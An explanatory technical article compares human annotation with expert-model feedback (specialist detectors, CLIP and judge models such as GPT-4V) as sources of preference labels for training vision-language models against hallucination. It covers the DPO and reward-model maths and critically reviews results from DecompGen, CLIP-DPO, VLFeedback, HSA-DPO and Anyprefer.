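# Expert-Model Feedback and Human Annotation as Sources of Preference Data for Vision-Language Models

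## Preference pairs for vision-language models and who labels them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually make one by joining an image encoder to a language model, training the combined model on captioned images, and then training it on example dialogues about images. Some add a further stage, preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same image and prompt, with the better response labeled. The labels can come from people or from other models. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so some developers may prefer the cheaper labels from models, but those models make mistakes of their own, which a model trained on their labels may learn.

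Suppose a prompt asks for a description of a photograph of a pavement café. In the photograph, two people sit at a small table, a bicycle leans against the wall to their left, and a sign over the door reads "OPEN". One response mentions the people, the table and the bicycle. The other also mentions a dog asleep under the table, although there is no dog in the photograph.

A preference pair for a vision-language model consists of an image, a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is preferred. Researchers call the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected". For example, if one response describes a dog that is not in the photograph, the label might favour the response that leaves the dog out. The description of the dog is a hallucination, meaning a statement in a response that the image does not support. Miscounting the people in a photograph or putting a bicycle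 on the wrong side is also a hallucination.

### How a label becomes a training signal

A label is only a choice, and training needs a number to push up or down. The usual bridge is a statistical model of choices, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) credits to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Write $m$ for the image, $x$ for the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two responses. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a score $r$, its reward, and sets the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

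$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid m, x) = \frac{e^{r(m,x,y_1)}}{e^{r(m,x,y_1)} + e^{r(m,x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(m,x,y_1) - r(m,x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the dogless description scores two points higher, its chance is 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. A label therefore carries no information about whether the better response is good.

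A reward model is a network that learns to produce $r$ from preference pairs. With $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $D$ for the dataset, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(m,x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(m,x,y_w) - r_\phi(m,x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. On the café pair this loss is 0.13 if the reward model puts the dogless description two points ahead, and 2.13 if it puts the dog two points ahead. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the vision-language model then generates new responses, receives scores for them from the reward model, and shifts towards whatever scores well.

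Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal as RLHF:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(m,x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid m,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,x)\big]$$

The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid m,x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen copy from before training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. The problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*$:

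$$\pi^*(y \mid m,x) = \frac{1}{Z(m,x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,x)\, e^{r(m,x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(m,x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Since $Z$ depends only on the image and the prompt, it is the same for both responses and drops out of the difference in the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is the DPO loss:

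$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(m,x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m,x)}\right)\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues wrote the DPO loss for text alone, and work on vision-language models adds the image $m$ as a condition. At the start of training, the two copies of the model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair carries the same weight. After that, the loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders against the label. This is useful when the label is right, but it also gives extra weight to wrongly labeled pairs that the model had ordered correctly.

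Neither loss has a term for who or what labelled the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues describe what they fit as the human preference distribution, but if an object detector labels the pairs, the same equations fit the detector's labels.

### Ways of getting a label

The most direct method is to show a person both responses and ask which is better. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used this method for LLaVA-RLHF, the name of both the model and its preference data. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs, choosing the response with fewer hallucinations or, in case of a tie, the one that was more helpful or less incorrect.

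Longer responses are harder to rank. One description might invent a dog while another puts a bicycle on the wrong side. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) report in *RLHF-V* that annotators usually cannot agree on an overall ranking when each response has its own merits and flaws. They instead had annotators rewrite the faulty passages in responses to 1,400 prompts from a vision-language model called Muffin. The original became the rejected response and the corrected version the chosen one. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. Objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5% and attributes such as colour 10.0%. The rest were actions and miscellaneous errors.

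RLHF-V argues for correction by dividing the difference between two responses into three parts: the behaviour people care about, superficial habits that happen to accompany it (such as a favourite word), and random variation in phrasing. Two independently written descriptions differ in all three, so it is hard to learn from the label which part determined it. Deleting only the mention of the dog isolates the part that matters. The RLHF-V training method also modifies DPO to give corrected words more weight than unchanged ones.

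Specialist models, each built for one narrow task, can label preference pairs in place of a person. For example, an object detector can search the photograph for a dog. *Decompose and Leverage Preferences from Expert Models for Improving Trustworthiness of MLLMs* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds its labels from many small checks of this kind. According to the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), CLIP-DPO relies on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

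A judge model is a general-purpose vision-language model that reads the image, the prompt and the whole response, then scores the response or compares it with others. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of 2023, as its judge. Judge models can also correct responses. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4V to make minimal corrections to faulty sentences, much as the RLHF-V annotators did. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), two judges vet existing pairs, and a pair passes if either approves, but the paper states that approval is not independently established ground truth.

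The last method adds an error to a copy of a correct description, such as a dog that isn't in the image. The original is known to be better, so nobody has to compare the two. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model this way by pairing web captions with deliberately altered versions of them. They used no human preference labels, though labelled data helped them choose which layer of the network to read. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) objects that a reward model may learn to recognise the pattern of the editing and generalise poorly. Yang and colleagues object that the inserted errors are not ones the trained model made itself, and a model gains little from learning to avoid errors it never makes.

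In practice, projects mix these methods. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had annotators rank responses. When all the responses were poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were good, they added a deliberate error to one. Some projects use no outside labeller. In SIMA, which the survey by Yu and colleagues also covers, the model being trained ranks its own responses.

### Two meanings of "expert model"

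Papers use the term "expert" in different senses that are easy to confuse. Cao and colleagues use it for narrow models, namely a detector, a text reader, and a model that answers short questions about an image. In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) refer to "expert models like GPTs", meaning general models stronger than the one in training. Yang and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include people as well as models: "experts (AI or human)".

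The difference matters because the two kinds of model make different errors. A detector may miss a small dog, but it does not read the responses, so fluent prose cannot sway it as it might sway GPT-4V. Here, an "expert model" is any model, other than the one being trained, whose output decides which response is preferred. This excludes human labelers, who are called annotators, and models that rank their own responses. A "specialist model" is a narrow expert model, such as a detector, and a "judge model" is a general one, such as GPT-4V.

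### Four decisions behind a dataset

Building a preference dataset involves other choices besides who labels it. The survey by Yu and colleagues separates data sources, model responses and preference annotations. It helps to divide preference annotations further into the labeller and the criteria, since a person and a judge model can follow the same instructions and two groups of people can follow different ones.

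| Dataset | Images and prompts | Responses | Labeller | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues | 10,000 held-out conversations from the LLaVA training data | Samples from the team's own fine-tuned model | Crowdworkers | Fewer hallucinations, then helpfulness |
| RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues | 1,400 prompts, partly from an existing dataset and partly written by GPT-4 | Muffin's output and a corrected version of it | Human annotators | Hallucinated passages only |
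| VLFeedback, Li and colleagues | 82,400 instructions from existing datasets | A pool of 12 models | GPT-4V | Helpfulness, visual faithfulness, ethics |
| MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues | 30,000 queries drawn from 10 million | Large models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 50 annotators | Helpfulness, faithfulness, ethics, and an overall ranking |

The images and prompts in a preference dataset determine which situations it covers. A thousand café scenes won't help a model learn to read a bar chart, however good the labels are. The responses determine which errors labellers can penalise, so they can't mark down an invented animal if no response contains one. A pair is on-policy when the model being trained wrote both responses, as in LLaVA-RLHF. MM-RLHF takes its responses from other models, most of them much larger.

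Changing the criteria can reverse a label even when everything else stays the same. Suppose the response with the dog also quotes the sign and describes the bicycle in detail, while the other says only "two people at a café". Under the LLaVA-RLHF instructions, the short response wins because avoiding hallucination takes priority. Li and colleagues average the ratings for their three criteria. If the detailed response got 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and the short one got 2, 5 and 5, the averages would be 4.3 and 4.0, and the detailed response would win. Both labels are correct under their respective criteria. The annotation guideline in *Omni-Reward* (2025) addresses this by having annotators name the dimension on which they find one response better.

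Datasets in published comparisons rarely differ in only one design decision. In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues report that their 1,400 corrections outperformed LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons. On a test of 146 items, human evaluators found object hallucinations in 21.9% of RLHF-V's responses and 37.7% of LLaVA-RLHF's. Humans labelled both datasets, but the prompts, the responses, the form of the label and the starting model all differed. RLHF-V's starting model, Muffin, had a rate of 33.6% before any correction, already lower than LLaVA-RLHF's final rate. The drop from 33.6% to 21.9% is better evidence for the RLHF-V recipe than the gap between the two finished models, although the recipe also included changes unrelated to preferences, such as leaving out image cropping. Comparisons between a human-labelled dataset and a model-labelled one call for even more caution.

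### From 2023 to 2026

LLaVA-RLHF appeared in September 2023 and RLHF-V in December. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists RLHF-V at 5,700 pairs, but the results in the RLHF-V paper are based on 1,400. Automatic labelling also arrived in 2023, with HA-DPO, which used GPT-4 to find and rewrite hallucinations, and the first version of VLFeedback. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) explains the turn to AI feedback as a way to cut annotation costs. Cao and colleagues followed in 2024 with feedback from specialist models.

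Human labelling then came back at a larger scale. MM-RLHF, from February 2025, has 120,000 ranked pairs, which its annotators took two months to produce. Zhang and colleagues knew that models were cheaper, but chose people because they judged that the models of the time could not detect fine differences between close responses.

Human annotation and expert-model feedback are both still used as sources of preference data. *Learning What Matters* (2026) pools about 414,000 preference samples from seven datasets. Models labeled three of them, and people mostly gave or checked the labels in the other four. *P²-DPO* (2026) presents a method that uses neither human nor outside AI labels, but it still includes RLHF-V's human corrections as a baseline.

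## How expert models label preference pairs

An expert model labels a preference pair by choosing between two responses to an image and a prompt. Cao and colleagues' DecompGen splits a response into small claims and has specialist models check each one. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) gives each caption a single score for how well it matches the image. Judge models rate whole responses or sentences, sometimes with help from specialist models. All of these methods leave some claims unchecked, and errors in those claims don't affect the label.

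### Claim by claim: DecompGen

Cao and colleagues objected to all the usual sources of labels. Human annotation is expensive and can be biased. Pairs made by fixed rules are formulaic and unnatural. Judge models avoid both problems, but checking a single sentence can require several skills at once. To check "two people standing to the left of the sign", a model has to find the people and the sign, count the people and compare positions. Earlier tests had found vision-language models weak at combining skills like this, especially at spatial relations. Most projects also used closed judge models such as GPT-4, which are expensive to run on a large dataset.

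DecompGen works in two steps. First, a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, extracts claims that can be checked against the image. These claims are of five kinds: object existence, object count, object attributes, relations between objects, and the content of text in the image. The prompt for each kind includes eight worked examples. A sentence like "The atmosphere is warm and festive" should produce no claims, because it is subjective.

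In the second step, DecompGen sends each claim to a specialist model. OWL-ViT, an object detector that accepts any object name, searches the image and returns a box and a confidence value for each match. DecompGen ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.25. To check a count, it compares the number of boxes with the number in the response. EasyOCR reads the text in the image, and a quotation passes only if it matches exactly. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, checks most attributes and relations by answering yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the sign green?" A small grammar model filters out badly formed questions.

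Fixed rules check claims about position and size instead. Left and right are decided by comparing the centres of the boxes. If the box around the bicycle runs from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and the box around a person from $x'_1$ to $x'_2$, the bicycle is to the left when $x_1 + x_2 < x'_1 + x'_2$. One matching pair of boxes is enough, so in a crowd the claim passes if a single person is on the correct side. The rules are crude in other ways. Two objects count as "near" if their centres are close either horizontally or vertically, so a bicycle and a table at opposite ends of the pavement can pass because they are at the same height in the picture. An object is "large" if its box takes up more than 40% of the image's width or height, so the result depends on how close the camera was.

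A claim scores 0 if it passes and −1 if it fails. When the detector can't find an object, DecompGen skips any further claims about it, so an invented dog isn't penalised again for its colour. The score of a response $y$ is a weighted average over the claims that remain:

$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad s_i \in \{0, -1\}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of claim $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The response with the higher average becomes the chosen one.

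For the café photograph, one response might say that two people are at a small table, with a bicycle to their left and a sign that reads "OPEN". The other might leave out the sign and add a dog sleeping under the table. With equal weights and no mistakes by the specialists, the scores are as follows.

| Claim | Check | Response with the sign | Response with the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, table and bicycle exist | Detector | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
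| There are two people | Number of boxes | 0 | 0 |
| The table is small | Size of the box | 0 | 0 |
| The bicycle is left of the people | Position of the boxes | 0 | 0 |
| A sign exists | Detector | 0 | not claimed |
| The text is "OPEN" | Text reader | 0 | not claimed |
| A dog exists | Detector | not claimed | −1 |
| The dog is sleeping, and is under the table | None | not claimed | skipped |
| **Average** | | **0 ÷ 8 = 0** | **−1 ÷ 7 = −0.14** |

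The response with the sign is correctly chosen. If EasyOCR misread the sign, the first response would drop to −1 ÷ 8, or −0.125, and still win narrowly. But if the second response had also correctly mentioned some chairs and a wall, its average would be −1 ÷ 9, or −0.11, and it would be chosen despite the invented dog. Averaging keeps long responses from losing just because they contain more claims, but it also lets correct details reduce the penalty for an error.

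Cao and colleagues checked the first 50 cases by hand and found that the text reader was right only 50% of the time, so a misread sign is a realistic error. The size rules were right in 92.9% of cases, the position rules in 88.5% and the detector in 86.8%. BLIP-2 was right in 79.4% of cases for general relations and 76.2% for general attributes. These figures measure each step separately and exclude errors carried over from earlier steps. A claim about position needs two detections and a comparison. If the errors are independent, all three steps are right about 67% of the time (0.868 × 0.868 × 0.885).

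The language model makes mistakes too. In 30 responses that the team examined, 77% of its errors were invalid claims, such as listing "other" as an object. It also shortened "restaurant sign" to "restaurant" and sometimes added a claim that the response didn't contain. It missed fewer than 10% of the claims it should have found.

### What DecompGen's labels did in training

Cao and colleagues built their dataset, DGPref, from responses to eight differently worded requests for a detailed image description. They focused on descriptions because vision-language models are prone to hallucinate in them. The images came from Visual Genome, a set of photographs with dense human annotations of objects and relations. DecompGen scored the responses, and the team combined them into 52,000 pairs covering 16,000 images.

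They then trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on the pairs using DPO. On Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions, the share of responses that mentioned at least one nonexistent object fell from 54.7% to 10.3%. On AMBER, a larger test that also covers attributes and relations, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 7.8%. The descriptions covered 51.2% of the annotated content in AMBER's images, compared with 51.8% before, so the model doesn't seem to have cut its hallucinations simply by saying less. Accuracy on two standard question-answering tests stayed the same or fell slightly.

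The team also asked four researchers to compare responses from before and after training on 30 test items. They preferred the later response 88.3% of the time. Two researchers rated each item, and they agreed little more than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 for overall preference and 0.13 for which response had fewer errors. The raters clearly favored the later responses, but the exact percentage is not very informative because agreement was so low.

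In further experiments, Cao and colleagues changed one part of the labelling at a time. When they used only the claims about whether objects exist, LLaVA-1.5 still did well on Object HalBench, at 13.3%. It did worse on MMHal-Bench, a set of 95 questions that also tests attributes, counts and relations, where its hallucination rate was 45%, compared with 36% with all five kinds of claim. Its descriptions also covered less of the image, with AMBER coverage falling to 43.8%.

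The quality of the detector made a much larger difference. Lowering its confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.1 makes it report more objects that aren't there, so more invented objects pass. With existence-only labels from this looser detector, the Object HalBench rate was 42.7% instead of 13.3%, which removed most of the benefit even though the images, responses and training method were the same.

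In another run, the team replaced the detector with human annotations of the objects in each image. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench dropped to 1.3%, but that test is scored with the same kind of annotations. On MMHal-Bench the rate rose to 74%, worse than the untrained model's 57%. Cao and colleagues point out that the annotations cover only 80 categories of object and miss some of the objects in an image. A response that correctly mentions an unlisted object can therefore lose to one that doesn't. They take this as a sign that human annotation is limited in diversity and coverage. But the annotators had listed objects for another purpose and never saw the responses. The experiment shows the danger of treating an incomplete list as complete, and provides little evidence about what would happen if people compared the responses themselves.

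The experiments on the amount of data call for similar caution, because DecompGen labelled every pair in them. Before training, another vision-language model, Qwen-VL-Chat, had a hallucination rate of 36.0% on Object HalBench. The rate rose to 47% with 1,000 pairs, then fell to 16.3% with 10,000, 13% with 26,000 and 8% with 52,000. Cao and colleagues compare the first two sizes with the human datasets RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF and conclude that human labelling is limited by its scale. However, the results only show how many automatic labels a model needs. It may need fewer careful human corrections, as RLHF-V's improvement from only 1,400 suggests.

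DecompGen can't check claims outside its five kinds, such as why the people are at the café or whether they are enjoying themselves. It doesn't test background knowledge either, although another specialist could be added for that. It has particular trouble with words for professions, such as "pitcher" in a baseball scene, because identifying a pitcher takes more than detecting a person. It also can't penalise omissions, so "Two people are at a table" can get the best possible score, 0, as easily as a full and accurate description can.

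### One score per caption: CLIP-DPO

CLIP-DPO doesn't break up the response at all. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on hundreds of millions of images and their captions. One network turns an image $m$ into a list of numbers $f(m)$, and the other turns a text $y$ into a list $g(y)$ of the same length. Training brings the two lists closer together when the image and text belong together and pushes them apart when they don't. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the lists, here multiplied by 100 to match the scale of the published thresholds:

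$$s(m,y) = 100 \cdot \frac{f(m) \cdot g(y)}{\lVert f(m) \rVert\, \lVert g(y) \rVert}$$

Ouali and colleagues saw two advantages in using CLIP rather than GPT-4V as a labeller. CLIP costs nothing per request, and its continuous scores show how much better one caption is than another. GPT-4V also hallucinates, which can make its labels wrong.

Before building a dataset, the team tested whether CLIP could recognise hallucinations. They took 1,000 detailed captions and had GPT-4 write three false versions of each, one with an added object, one with a changed attribute and one with a changed relation. For a black dog standing on grass in an orange vest, for example, GPT-4 added a ball, made the dog dark brown, or had it sit down. The team then kept only the false captions that LLaVA-1.5 was more likely to produce than the original. That left 61 captions with an added object, 76 with a changed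 attribute and 119 with a changed relation. CLIP scored the original higher than the false version in at least 59% of cases for every type of error, and in 83% for added objects.

Ouali and colleagues take the result as evidence that CLIP can provide a reliable training signal. This seems fair for added objects, although 83% of 61 captions is only about 51. The lower figure of 59% is less convincing, because guessing would be right half the time and, with 76 or 119 cases, 59% is barely distinguishable from that. The test does concentrate on hard cases, since LLaVA-1.5 already favoured the true caption over more than 88% of the false ones of each type. But GPT-4 wrote the errors, so they may differ from the ones a vision-language model makes on its own.

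The full method starts with about 2.9 million images that developers had already used to train MobileVLM-v2, a family of small vision-language models. The MobileVLM-v2 models describe each image in response to five different prompts, and CLIP ranks the captions. Several filters then remove unsuitable material:

- Images of text receive unusually high CLIP scores, so the team keeps only some of them.
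- Captions with a score below about 28 are removed, as are long captions, because CLIP learned mainly from short texts.
- The two captions in a pair must be of similar length and their scores must differ by more than about 2 points.
- Of the pairs that qualify for an image, only the one with the largest difference stays.

Suppose CLIP gives 31.0 to an accurate caption of the café and 28.5 to a similar one that adds a dog. The 2.5-point difference is large enough to keep the pair. If the second caption instead puts the bicycle on the wrong side, it might score 30.6, and the pair would be discarded. The margin protects against unreliable labels, but it also excludes errors that barely change CLIP's score, so the model isn't trained on them.

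The final dataset has 750,000 pairs. About 50,000 of them are questions with a right and a wrong answer. A language model based on Mistral 7B writes each question and both answers from the generated captions, without seeing the image, and decides which answer is correct. CLIP plays a smaller part in these pairs, only filtering out questions and correct answers that match the image poorly.

After training on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 16.6% of its AMBER descriptions, down from 36.4%, while coverage fell from 51.0% to 47.8%. The hallucination rate rose in the smaller MobileVLM-v2 models, from 8.9% to 10.8% with 1.7 billion parameters and from 11.1% to 13.1% with 3 billion. Ouali and colleagues still report a gain for both because AMBER's overall score also includes yes-or-no questions, on which all the models did better. LLaVA-1.5 also lost about two points on a test of reading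 text in images, and the smallest MobileVLM-v2 lost more than four.

The choice of CLIP model also mattered. Without preference training, the smallest MobileVLM-v2 had an overall AMBER score of 81.4. When Ouali and colleagues labelled the pairs with a large CLIP trained on filtered data, training on them raised the score to 85.3. With labels from an older, smaller CLIP, it fell to 79.8. They attribute the difference to the strength of the scorer. Another possible reason is that MobileVLM-v2's image encoder is almost the same network as the smaller CLIP, so both may miss the same details.

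CLIP gives each caption a single score, which doesn't show which claim is wrong, or whether any is. In one published pair, the chosen caption describes an Apple computer and a laptop on a desk, and the rejected one describes a laptop and a desktop computer on a desk. Both could be true, and the label may only reward naming the brand. The preliminary test suggests that CLIP checks relations and attributes weakly at best. The labels don't cover errors late in a long description, because the filters remove long captions.

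### A rating for the whole response: VLFeedback

A judge model can assess things that a detector or a similarity score can't, such as whether a response answers the question. Li and colleagues needed this breadth for VLFeedback because its instructions cover not only descriptions but also conversations, standard academic tasks, questions with misleading premises, documents, medical images, and prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

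For each instruction, the team collected responses from at least four models in their pool. They then sent GPT-4V the image, the instruction, four responses and the guidelines for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics in a single request, which kept the cost down. GPT-4V explained its ratings. In each pair, the team labeled the response with the higher average rating as preferred, and they discarded ties. Four responses can form six pairs, and the dataset has 399,400 pairs.

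The labeling model may write that there is no dog in the photograph, but DPO uses only the final choice. The ratings may also be less independent than they look. Li and colleagues found that the scores for helpfulness and visual faithfulness had very similar distributions, and they suggest that a response's helpfulness influenced how faithful GPT-4V judged it to be. A detailed description that mentions a nonexistent dog could then still score well on faithfulness because the rest of it was useful.

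GPT-4V also wrote some of the responses it rated. It gave its own responses an average of 4.70 out of 5, and those of the next-best model 3.95. To test whether the ratings mostly reflected a preference for GPT-4V or for longer responses, Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on pairs labelled by each of those rules. On the perception part of MME, a broad test of vision-language models, the score fell from 1,439 to 1,210 when GPT-4V's response always won, and to 1,334 when the longest response always won. Training on the actual ratings raised it to 1,540, so the ratings evidently contained information that the simple rules did not.

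Silkie, the model trained on the actual ratings, scored 3.02 on MMHal-Bench, up from 2.89, even though its average response grew from 22.3 to 27.3 words and longer responses usually contain more hallucinations. Training on the full dataset had little effect on safety because only a small part of it dealt with harmful prompts. Training a separate model on that part alone raised its average safety score from 5.71 to 7.19.

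GPT-4V is not restricted to certain types of claim, so the gaps in its checking are harder to list than DecompGen's. It can comment on a mood, a medical finding or a position in the image. But the VLFeedback process does not verify these comments, and Li and colleagues found that GPT-4V had misread the image in some of the disagreements with human annotators that they examined.

### Smaller units and open judges: RLAIF-V and HSA-DPO

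RLAIF-V, which several of the RLHF-V researchers introduced in 2024, splits each response into claims and has an open vision-language model judge them one at a time. The combined results determine which response is better. According to Cao and colleagues, the judge has 34 billion parameters, about eight times as many as DecompGen's specialists put together. Unlike DecompGen, RLAIF-V uses the same model for every kind of claim. The judge doesn't have to assess a whole paragraph at once, but if it is bad at telling left from right, a shorter question won't necessarily help. Claims that depend on several sentences together, such as an overall interpretation of a scene, are also hard to assess in pieces. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the model trained with RLAIF-V mentioned nonexistent objects in 8.5% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 10.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and 8.0% for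 Qwen-VL-Chat when those models were trained on DGPref.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, used expensive judge models only to train a cheaper one. In their method, HSA-DPO, GPT-4 and GPT-4V first label a small set of responses sentence by sentence. The label for each hallucination gives its type (object, attribute or relationship), its severity from 1 to 3, and a reason for each. A wrong minor detail gets a 1, while an invented element that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene gets a 3.

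For image descriptions, Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the response and the human annotations from Visual Genome instead of the image, because they expected this to be more accurate than relying on the image alone. The AI labels therefore depended partly on human work. As with the 80-category list in DecompGen's experiment, GPT-4 might count a correct mention of an object as a hallucination if the annotators had overlooked that object.

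The team then trained an open vision-language model to reproduce the labels. On MHaluBench, a test of hallucination detection, this detector classified 86.9% of text segments correctly, compared with 84.6% for GPT-4V with visual tools. On a second test, which the team labelled themselves, the detector identified the type of hallucination with 74.3% accuracy, and GPT-4V with 40.6%. The detector's training on the same categories as the test may explain part of that gap.

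The detector marks the faulty sentences in a response, and LLaVA rewrites them. The original and rewritten responses form a preference pair, as in RLHF-V. In the café description, the detector would mark the sentence about the dog, and LLaVA would remove or change it. The team found the marking essential. When LLaVA rewrote the responses without it, the trained model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 42.1%, compared with 5.3% for the full method.

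HSA-DPO also builds severity into training. Using the notation from the DPO loss, with $S$ for the average severity across all the sentences in the rejected response, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m,x)} - S \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m,x)}\right]\right)$$

If a description has four sentences and one contains an invented dog of severity 3, $S$ is 0.75. If its only error is a wrong colour of severity 1, $S$ is 0.25. At the start of training, the first pair lowers the probability of the rejected response three times as strongly as the second. Both effects are weaker than in ordinary DPO, where $S = 1$, so the weights change the priority given to different errors. The benefit was fairly small. Severity weights reduced the hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 5.3%,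 from 6.7% with ordinary DPO on the same pairs.

The detector only covers object, attribute and relationship errors, so it would miss the bad reasoning in a response that describes the café correctly but concludes from the empty street that it must be closed. The method also doesn't address omissions, since it rewrites false sentences without looking for missing ones. LLaVA-1.5's coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 47.3%. Xiao and colleagues also saw only limited improvement on relations and actions, which they attribute to the small number of relationship errors in their data and the difficulty of the problem. The process as described has no second check on the rewritten text, so the chosen response could contain a new error by LLaVA.

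### A judge that consults specialists: Anyprefer

The remaining option is to give a judge model access to specialist models and let it make the final decision. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4V. For ordinary photographs, GPT-4o can call Florence-2 for object detection, BLIP-2 for short captions, and Grounded SAM, which finds objects and traces their outlines. For medical images, *Anyprefer* uses medical models instead.

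The model being trained writes five responses to the same prompt, so the pairs are on-policy. The specialist models extract information from the image, and GPT-4o, acting as the judge, uses it to score the responses. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, and GPT-4o also rates the quality of that pair. If the rating is too low, the system revises the instructions for both the model being trained and the judge, then tries again. The accepted pairs go into DPO training, and the improved model then writes the next round of responses. The published dataset has 58,000 pairs, including some for text-only tasks and robot control.

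Medical images are an exception. Zhou and colleagues found that the available medical models couldn't write responses good enough to use as the chosen ones, so they took those from the reference answers in existing datasets. The trained model supplied only the rejected responses.

Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o's judgements were 89.6% accurate with the specialists and the feedback loop and 67.2% accurate without them. The team selected 200 examples by hand, 100 for each condition, so the two groups contained different cases. The comparison also changed both components at once, but a separate experiment on training results added them one at a time. With GPT-4o alone as judge, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 67.90 across nine vision-language tests. Adding the specialists raised this to 68.82, and adding the feedback loop raised it to 69.61. On medical images, the average rose from 23.35 to 25.24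 with the specialists and to 30.60 with the loop. The specialists helped in both cases, but by much less than the jump in judging accuracy might suggest.

DecompGen uses specialists to search for each object named in a response. In the formal description of Anyprefer, the specialists instead work from the input and produce general information about the image, such as labelled boxes and a caption. If none of them detects a small dog under the table, GPT-4o has to judge without their help whether the dog exists. None of the three specialists is meant to read text, so GPT-4o also has to check any quotation from a sign on its own. Anyprefer can consider claims that no specialist covers, but for those it works like any other judge model. The quality check offers limited protection because GPT-4o both ranks the responses and performs the check.

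### Three sets of labels on one model

Researchers tested most of these methods on different models, so the results are hard to compare. Qwen-VL-Chat is an exception, because Cao and colleagues list its results before training and after training on three sets of automatic labels.

| Labels | Invented objects, Object HalBench | Hallucinations, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
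| None | 36.0% | 31.2% | 53.2% | 2.89 |
| VLFeedback: GPT-4V rates whole responses | 25.3% | 29.0% | 55.8% | 3.01 |
| HSA-DPO: a trained detector marks sentences | 11.0% | 19.0% | 52.4% | 3.07 |
| DGPref: specialists check claims | 8.0% | 10.0% | 54.0% | 3.19 |

The hallucination rates fall as the labels get finer, but the datasets also differ in the tasks they cover. DGPref consists entirely of image descriptions, the same task that Object HalBench and this part of AMBER test. VLFeedback's pairs cover many other tasks, so it trains a model less on describing photographs. A fairer comparison would apply all three labelling methods to the same responses.

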